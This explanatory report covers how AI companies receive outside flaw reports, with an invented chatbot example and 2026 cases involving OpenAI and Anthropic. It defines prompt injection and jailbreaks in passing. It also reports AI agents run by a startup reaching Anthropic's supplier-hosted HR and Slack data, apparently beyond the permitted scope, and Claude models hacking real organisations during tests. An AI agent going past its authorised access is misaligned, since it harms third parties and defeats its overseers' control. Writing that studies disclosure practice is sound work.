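# How companies should handle outside reports of flaws in released AI products

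## What outsiders find in AI products and how software companies receive such reports

Companies that sell chatbots, agents and other AI products learn about many of the flaws in them from people outside the company. Some are security researchers who look for weaknesses on purpose. Others are academics, journalists, or customers who come across a flaw while using the product. A third-party finding is a flaw in a released product that someone discovers without working for the company or having a contract to test it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call testing by a company's own staff first-party and testing by hired outsiders second-party. Software companies have dealt with outside reports of security holes for thirty years, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. AI companies have borrowed much of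 the procedure, though parts of it suit them poorly.

Take an invented shop that sells clothes online and has a chatbot on its website. Three messages reach it in one week.

- A customer asked where her parcel was, and the chatbot showed her a stranger's name, address and order.
- A student asked for a discount under several different names and got worse offers with some names than with others.
- A man asked about a coat he had already worn, and the chatbot promised him a full refund. The shop gives no refunds on worn clothes.

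The stranger's order points to a security vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone disrupt the system or reach data, accounts or functions they have no right to. The worse offers are biased behaviour, which is a type of behavioural flaw. Behavioural flaws lie in what a system says or does in use, and they can hurt people without any attacker. The refund is an unauthorised commitment, meaning a promise, price, policy or deal that an AI system states or agrees to without authority from the company or user it acts for. It needs a separate name because the customer may expect the shop to keep the promise.

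### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

People who handle such reports come from different professions and use different terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind a shared form for reporting AI flaws, defines four of them. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, but safety engineers use the term "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" to mean a threat to software.

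"Flaw" is the widest of the four terms because it applies whether or not anyone means harm, and whether or not harm has happened yet. Because the definition includes the word "implicit", the shop's worse offers are a flaw even if it never wrote down that a customer's name must not affect the discount. The standard definition of a vulnerability in the public catalogue of software weaknesses excludes them because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term to fill that gap. Their version is a little stricter because it covers unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so somebody must have defined the intent first.

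The same fault can start as a hazard and become an incident. A chatbot that might promise refunds is a hazard, and once it promises one to a customer, the shop has an incident. The two are easy to confuse when the fault is a security vulnerability. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued in 2020 by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, requires federal agencies to publish rules for receiving reports. It points out that confirming a vulnerability exists does not mean that anyone has used it, but if the vulnerability is serious, staff should check past records for signs of use. The shop with the leaked order already knows it has an incident, because one customer has read another's address.

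### From report to repair

Coordinated disclosure is the usual procedure for security vulnerabilities. The finder tells the company first and publishes later, leaving time for a repair. Two international standards describe the procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work between those steps. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell et al., 2023) turns the standards into a sequence of steps for US agencies. Neither these guidelines nor the CISA directive binds private companies, but a private company could follow both.

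A report can be lost before anyone at the company reads it. People who cannot find the right address may contact individual employees on social media or decide that reporting is not worth the trouble. CISA believes that reporting a vulnerability should be easier than tweeting about it. The *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks for a process that is clear, simple and secure. Once a report arrives, the company should acknowledge it. CISA recommends doing so within three business days and sees value in a reply from a named person.

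The company then triages the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. CISA recommends finishing this within seven days. Many reports don't get past this stage. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure between companies, lists the common problems: too little detail, irrelevant detail, or a flaw the company already knows about and is fixing.

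To reproduce the leak, an engineer at the shop logs in with a test account and asks the customer's question. Suppose a stranger's order appears again, and the engineer traces it to the program that fetches orders, which never checks who is asking. The engineer adds that check and tests it, and the customer who reported the leak can then confirm that it is gone. CISA recommends resolving a report within 90 days, as a target for the organisation to measure itself against rather than a deadline.

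The shop also needs to tell the other customers whose orders leaked. Schaffer and colleagues advise system owners to notify users when users need to do something, such as install an update, or when the vulnerability may already have done damage. Customers don't have to install anything when a website's chatbot is repaired, so the shop's notice would mostly be about the damage.

Publication usually waits for the repair, because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than users, as CERT/CC explains. The company cannot enforce the wait by itself, since anyone who knows about a vulnerability can publish at any time, and a reporter who hears nothing may do so to force a repair. People still disagree about how long the disclosure window, the time between private notice and publication, should last. Researchers are more flexible about it than companies may fear. In a US government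 survey that CISA cites, more than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline for a repair, but only 18% of those who expected a timeline thought a company should keep to it regardless of the particular bug. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collects earlier studies in which reporters complain about slow replies, disputes over severity and too little feedback.

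The last step is credit. A public thank-you costs nothing, though the company needs the reporter's permission first. Some companies also pay.

### Disclosure programmes and bug bounties

The main difference between a vulnerability disclosure programme and a bug bounty programme is that only the bug bounty programme pays finders. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a published channel with rules for sending in reports. *VDP vs BBP*, a guide from HackerOne, which hosts both kinds, lists five parts of a good one: a statement of purpose, the scope (which systems and kinds of flaw the company accepts), a safe harbour promising not to punish finders, instructions for submitting, and an explanation of how the company will judge reports. Many companies have less than this. Piao and colleagues used a separate category for companies with a bare security contact, which is an email address or web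 form with a few lines of text.

A bug bounty pays for valid reports, and may be open to everyone or only to invited testers. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Money attracts people who would not otherwise have looked for flaws, but it also attracts poor reports. CISA was warning about low-quality submissions in 2020, before anyone could use a language model to produce a plausible report in a minute. By July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub had split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A small company with two people answering email would probably do better to publish clear rules and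 not offer payment.

Neither kind of programme would necessarily help the student with the discounts or the man with the coat. Longpre and Appel note that AI developers that run bounties often restrict them to security, and ask for a wider scope. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that without a proper channel, reports about AI behaviour have tended either to disappear into a developer's inbox or to go straight onto social media.

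### What is different about AI products

The leaked order was easy to handle because it was an ordinary software bug reached through a chatbot. The refund and the discounts are harder to handle, first because they are harder to reproduce.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the shop's chatbot falsely promises the refund in one conversation out of 500. An engineer who asks the man's question ten times has about a 2% chance of seeing the false promise, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. Yet if 10,000 customers a day ask about returns, the chatbot will make about 20 such promises daily.

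Chance can also make an unbiased chatbot look biased. Suppose the chatbot offers a discount in three conversations out of ten, whatever the customer's name. If the student tries two names once each, the results will differ 42% of the time through luck alone. The student would have much stronger evidence after 500 conversations under each name, with nothing else changed. If one name got 150 discounts and the other 100, luck alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a thousand. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's output to say how often the bad output appears.

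The importance of a report depends on more than how often the flaw occurs. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is nearly useless to the company, and even thousands of them may change little, but a report that describes an easy way around the filter is useful. Other outputs are unacceptable even once. Somebody has to judge case by case where a fault falls between these extremes.

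Repairs are also less certain. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, so an engineer can often find and change the faulty line. A model uses probabilistic rules learned from very large amounts of data, and there may be no line to change. Cattell and colleagues list the alternatives as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. The shop could also try cruder fixes, such as rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions or sending every refund question to a person. Either might work, but the shop would have to rerun the conversations many times to find out. The man with the coat would have an even harder time checking a repair, because most commercial models run on the company's servers and users can't see which version they are talking to. If the promise stops appearing, he can't tell whether the shop repaired something or the model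 changed for another reason.

Some researchers think the difference matters less than this suggests. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. That seems right for the leaked order, and it avoids having to argue about whether the fault is an "AI" fault. The view is less helpful for the discounts, where nobody breaks in and no data leaks.

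In the discount case, the shop and the student may disagree about whether anything is wrong. The shop could answer that its offers follow purchase history and that her test accounts had none, and she can't see the data that would prove it. Cattell and colleagues worry that a report of bias may rest on a skewed sample, and that a company may dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that values are also involved, since deciding what counts as a reportable flaw means deciding how an AI system ought to behave. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reserves the security procedure for faults that are widely agreed to be undesirable and have a specific, feasible fix. It leaves most behavioural flaws to case-by-case judgement.

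### Who has to act

The shop probably did not build the model behind its chatbot. The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to customers. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. (In CERT/CC's guide, "deployer" has an older meaning, which is whoever must install a fix.) There may be other suppliers between developer and deployer, such as a firm that sells the chat window or the program that fetches orders.

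CISA suggests asking, for any system, who would be responsible for fixing a vulnerability in it. For the leaked order, that is whoever maintains the order-fetching program, which may be the shop or a supplier. The model's developer has nothing to repair. The refund is first the shop's responsibility, because the shop controls the chatbot's instructions and is the only party that can decide on the spot to pay the man. Either the developer or the shop could be responsible for the discounts. The model may have learned an association with certain names in training, which only the developer can correct at its source, or the shop may be giving the model customer profiles that produce the same effect.

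If the cause does lie in the model, the flaw probably affects other businesses besides the shop. The same flaw can recur across dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, yet reports often go to a single vendor. Competitors' models can have the flaw too, if they have similar designs or learned from similar data. Longpre and Appel count data providers, model-hosting services, app developers and government agencies among those who may need to hear of a flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the user's location (because laws differ) and how the user reached the model, since someone may use Anthropic's Claude on its own website, through a programming interface, or inside another company's product such as the code editor Cursor.

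The student knows none of this, and the only name on her screen is the shop's, so she writes to the shop. The developer will hear about the discounts only if someone there passes her message on.

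## A security flaw repaired within a day: Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026

On Saturday 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, from there, into OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI had not hired them. They reported the flaw the same day, and OpenAI confirmed a repair about 14 hours later. The main public record is the hour-by-hour timeline in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which the researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, published under their online handles, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. The timeline includes OpenAI's comment on the payment.

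### From a help forum to internal code

OpenAI has a public help forum where customers and staff can log in with their OpenAI accounts. The forum runs on software called Discourse, and the company that makes the software, also called Discourse, hosts the forum. Hacktron found a weakness in an image-processing component of the software and used it to take control of the forum. A separate weakness in OpenAI's login system then let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in there.

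People connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to services such as email, Slack and GitHub, so a stolen account can expose data from those services as well as old conversations. At least one of the employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code.

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Hacktron starts to examine how the forum software handles images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron gains control of the forum |
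| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bug bounty |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters staff accounts, opens a harmless change request in the internal code, adds this to its report and stops testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side |
| 25 July, no hour given | Hacktron reports the forum weakness to Discourse |
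| 26–28 July | Discourse replies on Sunday, has a fix ready on Monday and publishes an advisory on Tuesday |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 and marks the report as resolved |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account |

Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after its first look, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the team used Claude Opus 5 to chain the two flaws.

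The change request was a careful way for Hacktron to prove it had reached the code. It proposed an edit that would take effect only if someone approved it. Hacktron didn't need to read anything sensitive, and OpenAI's engineers could check the claim in their own system.

Hacktron entered the staff accounts after sending its report, so for several hours OpenAI had the report while outsiders were still going further into its systems. People dispute how far a tester may lawfully go without permission. The extra evidence may well have sped up the repair, and so may the messages Hacktron sent on X to friends at OpenAI. Most people who find a flaw have no such contacts. The timeline doesn't show whether engineers started work on a Saturday because of the official report or the messages.

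### OpenAI's work after the report

Under its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, before the usual triage and private repair. For a report that arrives on a Saturday, the target is Wednesday, so OpenAI was well ahead of it.

OpenAI probably confirmed the flaw quickly, since Hacktron's change request was in OpenAI's own code system. The next step is containment, which means stopping further damage before anyone fully understands the cause. OpenAI could have taken the forum offline, switched off its login button, ended every open session on the staff accounts or disconnected Codex from the code. Hacktron's timeline doesn't record which of these steps, if any, OpenAI took.

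The time of the repair is recorded, but its details are not, and OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw when The Hacker News covered the case in September. Discourse did not have its fix ready until Monday, so OpenAI apparently closed the route from the forum to the accounts without waiting for corrected forum software. That was the right order, because the accounts mattered far more than the forum and OpenAI could change its login system without anyone else's help.

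Then someone has to search the logs for earlier abuse, as CISA advises for serious vulnerabilities. The search was warranted here because someone else could have found the flaw months before Hacktron did. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, developers of the image component had changed the faulty code the year before without documenting the change as a security fix, and it never reached the copy that the forum used. OpenAI would have needed its own login records and the forum's server records, which Discourse presumably held as the host. It would also have had to separate Hacktron's activity from everyone else's, which is much easier with an exact list of times from the reporter.

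Neither Hacktron's timeline nor OpenAI's comment on the award mentions a log search, though OpenAI may well have done one. By contrast, after OpenAI fixed a different ChatGPT flaw in February 2026, reported by the security company Check Point, The Hacker News wrote that there was no evidence of malicious use.

The supplier's part is much better documented. Hacktron reported the flaw to Discourse through Discourse's reporting programme. Discourse fixed it and isolated its image processing from the rest of the system, so that a similar flaw would do less harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI contacted Discourse separately, though the researchers say they worked with both companies to coordinate the patch. OpenAI has a procedure for telling other companies about flaws in their products, which includes having a member of its disclosure team check whether OpenAI uses the affected product too. A company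 in this position shouldn't rely on the reporter to warn its supplier, because the next reporter may not do so.

The last decision is whom else to notify. Discourse had already patched the forums it hosts, but customers who ran their own copies needed the advisory because they had to rebuild them, and an ordinary update through the web interface might not have been enough. OpenAI's forum users had nothing to install, so under the test Schaffer and colleagues propose, they needed a notice only if the flaw might already have done damage. That depended on the log search. If complete logs showed that nobody except Hacktron had exploited the flaw, OpenAI could reasonably have told only the employees concerned. If the logs were incomplete, not notifying users would be harder to defend. The timeline has no entry for a notice to either group.

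### A flaw that runs through another company's software

When OpenAI paid the bounty, it said its programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum because Discourse hosts it. "The award recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse," the company wrote.

The exclusion makes sense because OpenAI can't give strangers permission to break into another company's servers, and paying for such a break-in would encourage other testers to try the same. Many bounty programmes have a similar exclusion.

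Hacktron found the flaw on OpenAI's side only because it took control of the forum. Its researchers suspected that the forum could give access to other OpenAI services, and they needed that control to test the idea. A tester who obeyed the rules could have reported only an untested suspicion about the login system, which OpenAI might have investigated or might have dismissed for lack of evidence.

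Hacktron could have been more cautious by attacking a copy of Discourse on its own computers and reporting the result to Discourse, without touching the live forum. Discourse would then have repaired the forum software, but the weakness in OpenAI's login system would have remained until someone found another way into the forum. OpenAI could spare testers this choice by giving them a practice forum with invented users, connected to a copy of its login system.

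OpenAI's statement also leaves open who should reward the work on the forum and whether testers who go beyond the program's scope have any protection. Hacktron's timeline lists no payment from Discourse. These questions will come up again, because AI products increasingly connect to other companies' services and attackers ignore scope. Hacktron searched for the image component and found it in software from Slack, Meta and GitHub.

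On 6 November OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). This means skilled people will look for such flaws, but it doesn't help a stranger who finds the next one and has no such arrangement with OpenAI.

### Parameter and the shared links

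Three months after Hacktron's report, another security company, Parameter, reported a flaw in ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation and send others the link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), Parameter's own account, describes a shared conversation that ran an attacker's code in the browser of any logged-in user who opened it. The code could list that user's conversations, fetch a private one and send it to an outside server.

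The flaw came from two ChatGPT features that were harmless separately, one for drawing graphs and one for previewing web pages. Here too the attack went through outside software, a mathematics library that ChatGPT used for its graphs. Parameter's first working version was a weak threat because the victim had to connect or use an app first. The researchers kept working until the victim only had to open the link.

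Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI raised its severity rating to critical on 21 October and finished the repair on 26 October, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). OpenAI paid $5,000. Parameter tested only on its own accounts, so it never accessed a real user's data.

Eight days is quick, though much slower than 14 hours. Three of the eight days passed before OpenAI gave the report its final rating, and anyone who knew the trick could have used it until the repair was complete. OpenAI could have contained the flaw sooner by switching off previews in shared conversations for a week, but Goyal doesn't say whether it did.

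Other reports to OpenAI have taken longer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI learned on 16 December 2025 of a flaw in Codex that exposed users' GitHub credentials, and had patched it by 5 February, 51 days later. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported to OpenAI that attackers could steal data through one of its agents without any action by the user. The Record wrote that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. All four repairs fall within the 90 days that CISA recommends, so the 14-hour repair of the flaw Hacktron reported is more an example of what is possible in an emergency than of what a reporter should expect.

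Parameter published two days after the repair, while Hacktron waited seven weeks. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT on its own servers, which protected everyone at once, so Parameter had little reason to wait. Hacktron's account also covered forum software that other organisations run themselves, and whatever Hacktron's reasons for waiting, the delay gave those organisations time to rebuild.

### Were the payments too small?

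Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called the $5,000 reward in Parameter's case "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious" (Willison, 2026, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*). OpenAI's maximum reward for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" at the time was $100,000, which it had raised from $20,000 in 2025.

The severity rating doesn't determine the reward either. OpenAI classified Parameter's report as P1, the highest priority on Bugcrowd's scale. It gave the same rating to a report of leaked personal data, for which it paid $2,000, according to *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026). OpenAI's older bounty terms on Bugcrowd gave it sole discretion to change a report's priority and reward based on likelihood or impact, and listed an ordinary range of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability. If that range still applied in 2026, Hacktron received the maximum reward for a vulnerability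 not considered exceptional.

Companies have reasons to pay less than the harm a flaw could do. A bounty only has to be large enough to get the flaw reported, and both reporters had other rewards. Hacktron and Parameter sell security work, and a detailed account of breaking into ChatGPT is good advertising. Hacktron was working with OpenAI by November. Higher payments can also bring in more worthless reports, like the flood Hale described at GitHub.

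AI also makes flaws easier to find, but that isn't a good reason for a company to pay less for reports. If a small team with a language model can get from a forum to internal code in three days, criminals with language models may be able to do the same. The company is paying to hear about a flaw before someone else uses it, and that becomes more valuable when more people can find it.

OpenAI seems to have decided that its rates were too low. At the start of November it changed its reward ranges, and the midpoints for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, six times what Parameter got. OpenAI also pays a bonus for high-quality reports, which may be a better way to deal with the many poor ones than keeping all rewards low.

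OpenAI promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days if the new ranges would have paid more. Parameter's award falls inside that period, but Hacktron's, from 1 September, is too old. Parameter's $5,000 looks low for a flaw in OpenAI's main product that exposed private conversations through an ordinary link. Hacktron's $6,500 is harder to judge because OpenAI has not described the flaw it was paying for and had ruled out half of the route in advance.

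### An agreed wrong, a repeatable fault and a specific repair

OpenAI and the people who reported the flaw may have disagreed about money and scope, but they had no reason to argue about whether anything was wrong. No company would defend letting a stranger read private conversations or propose changes to its internal code. The student who gets worse discounts under some names, by contrast, has to convince the company that something is wrong before anyone starts on a repair.

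Both faults were also repeatable. Parameter ran the automatic version of its attack three times in a separate account, once after a full reload of the page, and it worked each time. An engineer can follow the same steps to find out within minutes whether the report is true, and repeat them later to check the repair. Checking takes longer when a fault appears only rarely, as when a chatbot makes a false promise in one conversation out of 500.

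There was also something specific to change. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in 2023, it promised to credit people who reported a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change", according to Fortune (2023). That condition suits a faulty login system but is a poor fit for a model that has learned unwanted behaviour from its training data.

Some security flaws take longer to repair. In November 2025 the security company Tenable described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT that exposed it to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other material make a model act against its user. The Hacker News reported at the time that OpenAI had addressed some of them. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services, so hidden instructions have fewer ways to send data out.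 Users who switch it on lose some useful features.

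## Testing without permission: the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026

Hacktron got into OpenAI partly through a forum that OpenAI had put off limits, and OpenAI paid anyway. A similar problem at Anthropic ended in a public quarrel. On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents reached sales, HR and IT data through software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They didn't break into Claude or show that it behaves badly. The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within the permission it had. People who test chatbots also face questions about what they're permitted to do, usually without a lawyer to ask.

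### What the agents reached

Cathedral was a few months old. Its four founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report, in which the company wrote that its agents had needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the Post's article, lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced AI models among the data the agents reached.

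Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, which held business contacts at some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It also said Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the suppliers' tools. The two accounts can both be true if Cathedral's 12 hours covered only the successful part of the attack.

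*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed, and whether "the same day" means the day of the alarm or the day of the report. Anthropic then switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. It also told federal officials and said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. OpenAI publicly disclosed much less about containment after Hacktron's report.

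Alex Stamos, who runs information security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports Cathedral's finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral behaved properly.

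Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral had described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, and an unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that the report had caused alarm in the government. Cathedral has an interest in the findings seeming serious, since it sells security tools and at least three federal agencies have hired it, while Anthropic has an interest in them seeming minor. Salary records and Slack messages could help a spy plan a further attack, but neither company has described how someone could use them to reach the model weights.

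### Which rules were in dispute

Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty, according to 凤凰网, or under a vulnerability disclosure programme, according to Chowdhary. The two may well be the same, because Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme and now sends all reports to the bounty. Anthropic said Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

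The press accounts don't identify the rule that Cathedral supposedly broke, but Anthropic's published policies contain some candidates, including one about ownership. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes any system that a supplier owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic web address. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules are less clear. They offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for a flaw that another company repairs with Anthropic's coordination. Anthropic evidently expected some reports about other companies' software, but offering a reward for a report doesn't amount to giving permission to break in.

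Both policies require testers to stop once they have done enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, and forbid them to read communications or other data except by accident. Cathedral's agents read Slack messages and meeting transcripts, which appears to break these rules. But the list gives only the types of data, not the amounts, so an agent that opened one transcript, one job offer and one message would produce the same list as one that copied thousands of each. Hacktron avoided the problem by proving its access with a harmless change request.

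Cathedral may also have disclosed its findings too early. Anthropic's rules require testers to wait for its written confirmation before they tell the public or any third party about a vulnerability. Cathedral warned the suppliers, and its draft report reached both the Post and government officials. Anthropic may have agreed to some of this, but neither side has published the correspondence.

The argument about data, at least, should be possible to settle. Anthropic has its own records, and under the bounty rules, testers must put their HackerOne username in every request so that Anthropic can tell them apart from attackers. Cathedral can log every step its agents take, and someone independent could compare that log with Anthropic's records.

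### Permission can run out in the middle of a test

Suppose the invented clothes shop now has a disclosure programme that covers its website and chatbot. A tester opens two customer accounts of her own and checks whether one can read the other's orders. She has permission, she stays within the scope, and the shop has promised not to sue her.

She then discovers that the order-fetching program runs on a delivery firm's server. When she follows the flaw into the firm's database, her test goes outside the rules. This happens easily because a tester often can't see where one company's systems end and another's begin. It may happen more often with AI agents, which can enter another company's system before the person in charge notices. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic itself disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models hacked real organisations during the company's own tests.

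A tester has no permission if the company has no programme for outside testing, or if she ignores the one it has. She may still have a good reason to test. An independent audit of a company that doesn't want one has to start without its permission.

One test can fall into more than one of these categories, depending on whose system the tester has reached. Anthropic's bounty presumably covered Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, but Anthropic could not permit a break-in to the suppliers' tools, just as OpenAI could not permit one at Discourse. It is not publicly known whether any of the suppliers had programmes of their own, because Cathedral has withheld their names for security reasons. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the policy for vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in other people's software, covers closed-source products only where Anthropic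 has obtained authorisation.

Programmes also differ in how they treat testers who break the rules unintentionally. GitHub promises not to sue testers or report them to the police for "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. A tester who breaks a rule by mistake can therefore rely less on Anthropic's promise than on GitHub's, because Anthropic alone judges whether her effort was in good faith.

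### Asking a chatbot questions and entering a computer

The student who asked the shop's chatbot for discounts under several names did something different from Cathedral. She typed questions into the chatbot, as the shop invites the public to do, and didn't see anyone else's data. If she broke a rule, it was one in the shop's terms of service, such as a ban on false names.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Using one is usually more like asking a question than breaking into a system, because the tester receives text the model generated for her, which may be offensive or dangerous, but doesn't get into anyone's files. The difference shrinks when a chatbot can look things up or act in other systems. A tester who persuades a shop's chatbot to fetch a stranger's order has obtained private data, even if she only typed polite requests.

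Intention matters as well. The customer who asked where her parcel was and saw a stranger's address did nothing wrong. If she had then asked 200 more times to collect addresses, the shop would have reason to treat her as an intruder. Repeating the question once to confirm the flaw before reporting it would be much easier to defend.

### What the law allows a tester to do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to obtain information by exceeding the access one has. Companies can also sue under it, typically if they lose at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in can count towards that sum.

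The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. His department forbade such searches, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his login allowed him into the database. The Court treated access as either allowed or not, so someone who may enter a part of a computer doesn't break this law by entering for a bad reason. It did not decide whether a written rule can bar access or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

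On this reading the student is probably safe, since the shop left its gate open to everyone. A federal court in Washington had already considered a similar plan in Sandvig v. Barr (2020). Researchers wanted to create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, and the judge held that breaking the sites' terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the Act. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. Van Buren is less reassuring for Cathedral, because nobody had given its agents a login to Anthropic's HR data. Its legal position therefore depends heavily on how far the bounty's permission reached.

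In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing that is done solely to find or correct a security flaw, is designed to avoid harm, and produces results used mainly to improve security or safety. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, published in 2026, treats the policy as still in force. However, the policy can't stop a company from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges under state law, and a later administration could withdraw it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a test for biased discounts doesn't look for a security flaw.

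Terms of service are a contract between the company and its users. A breach may not be a crime, but the company can close the account or, less often, sue.

Copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it refused one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Security research already had an exemption, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had supported a similar one for AI.

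Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office, thought that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. Her reasoning is fairly persuasive, since an exemption from copyright law won't reopen an account that a company has closed. But the refusal to grant an exemption still leaves researchers who have to get round a technical barrier without clear protection, and the next exemptions in the three-year cycle are due in 2027.

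Belgian law goes further than US law. Since 2023 it has protected people who look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without permission, provided they have no intention to defraud or do harm and do only what the test requires. They must also report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and may not publish without the centre's agreement. Under such a law, the companies could still have argued over whether Cathedral's agents read more than they needed to, but Anthropic's own rules would have mattered less and a court would have made the final decision. The Belgian law covers vulnerabilities in networks and information systems, so it would probably not help someone who reports a biased chatbot.

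### Losing an account

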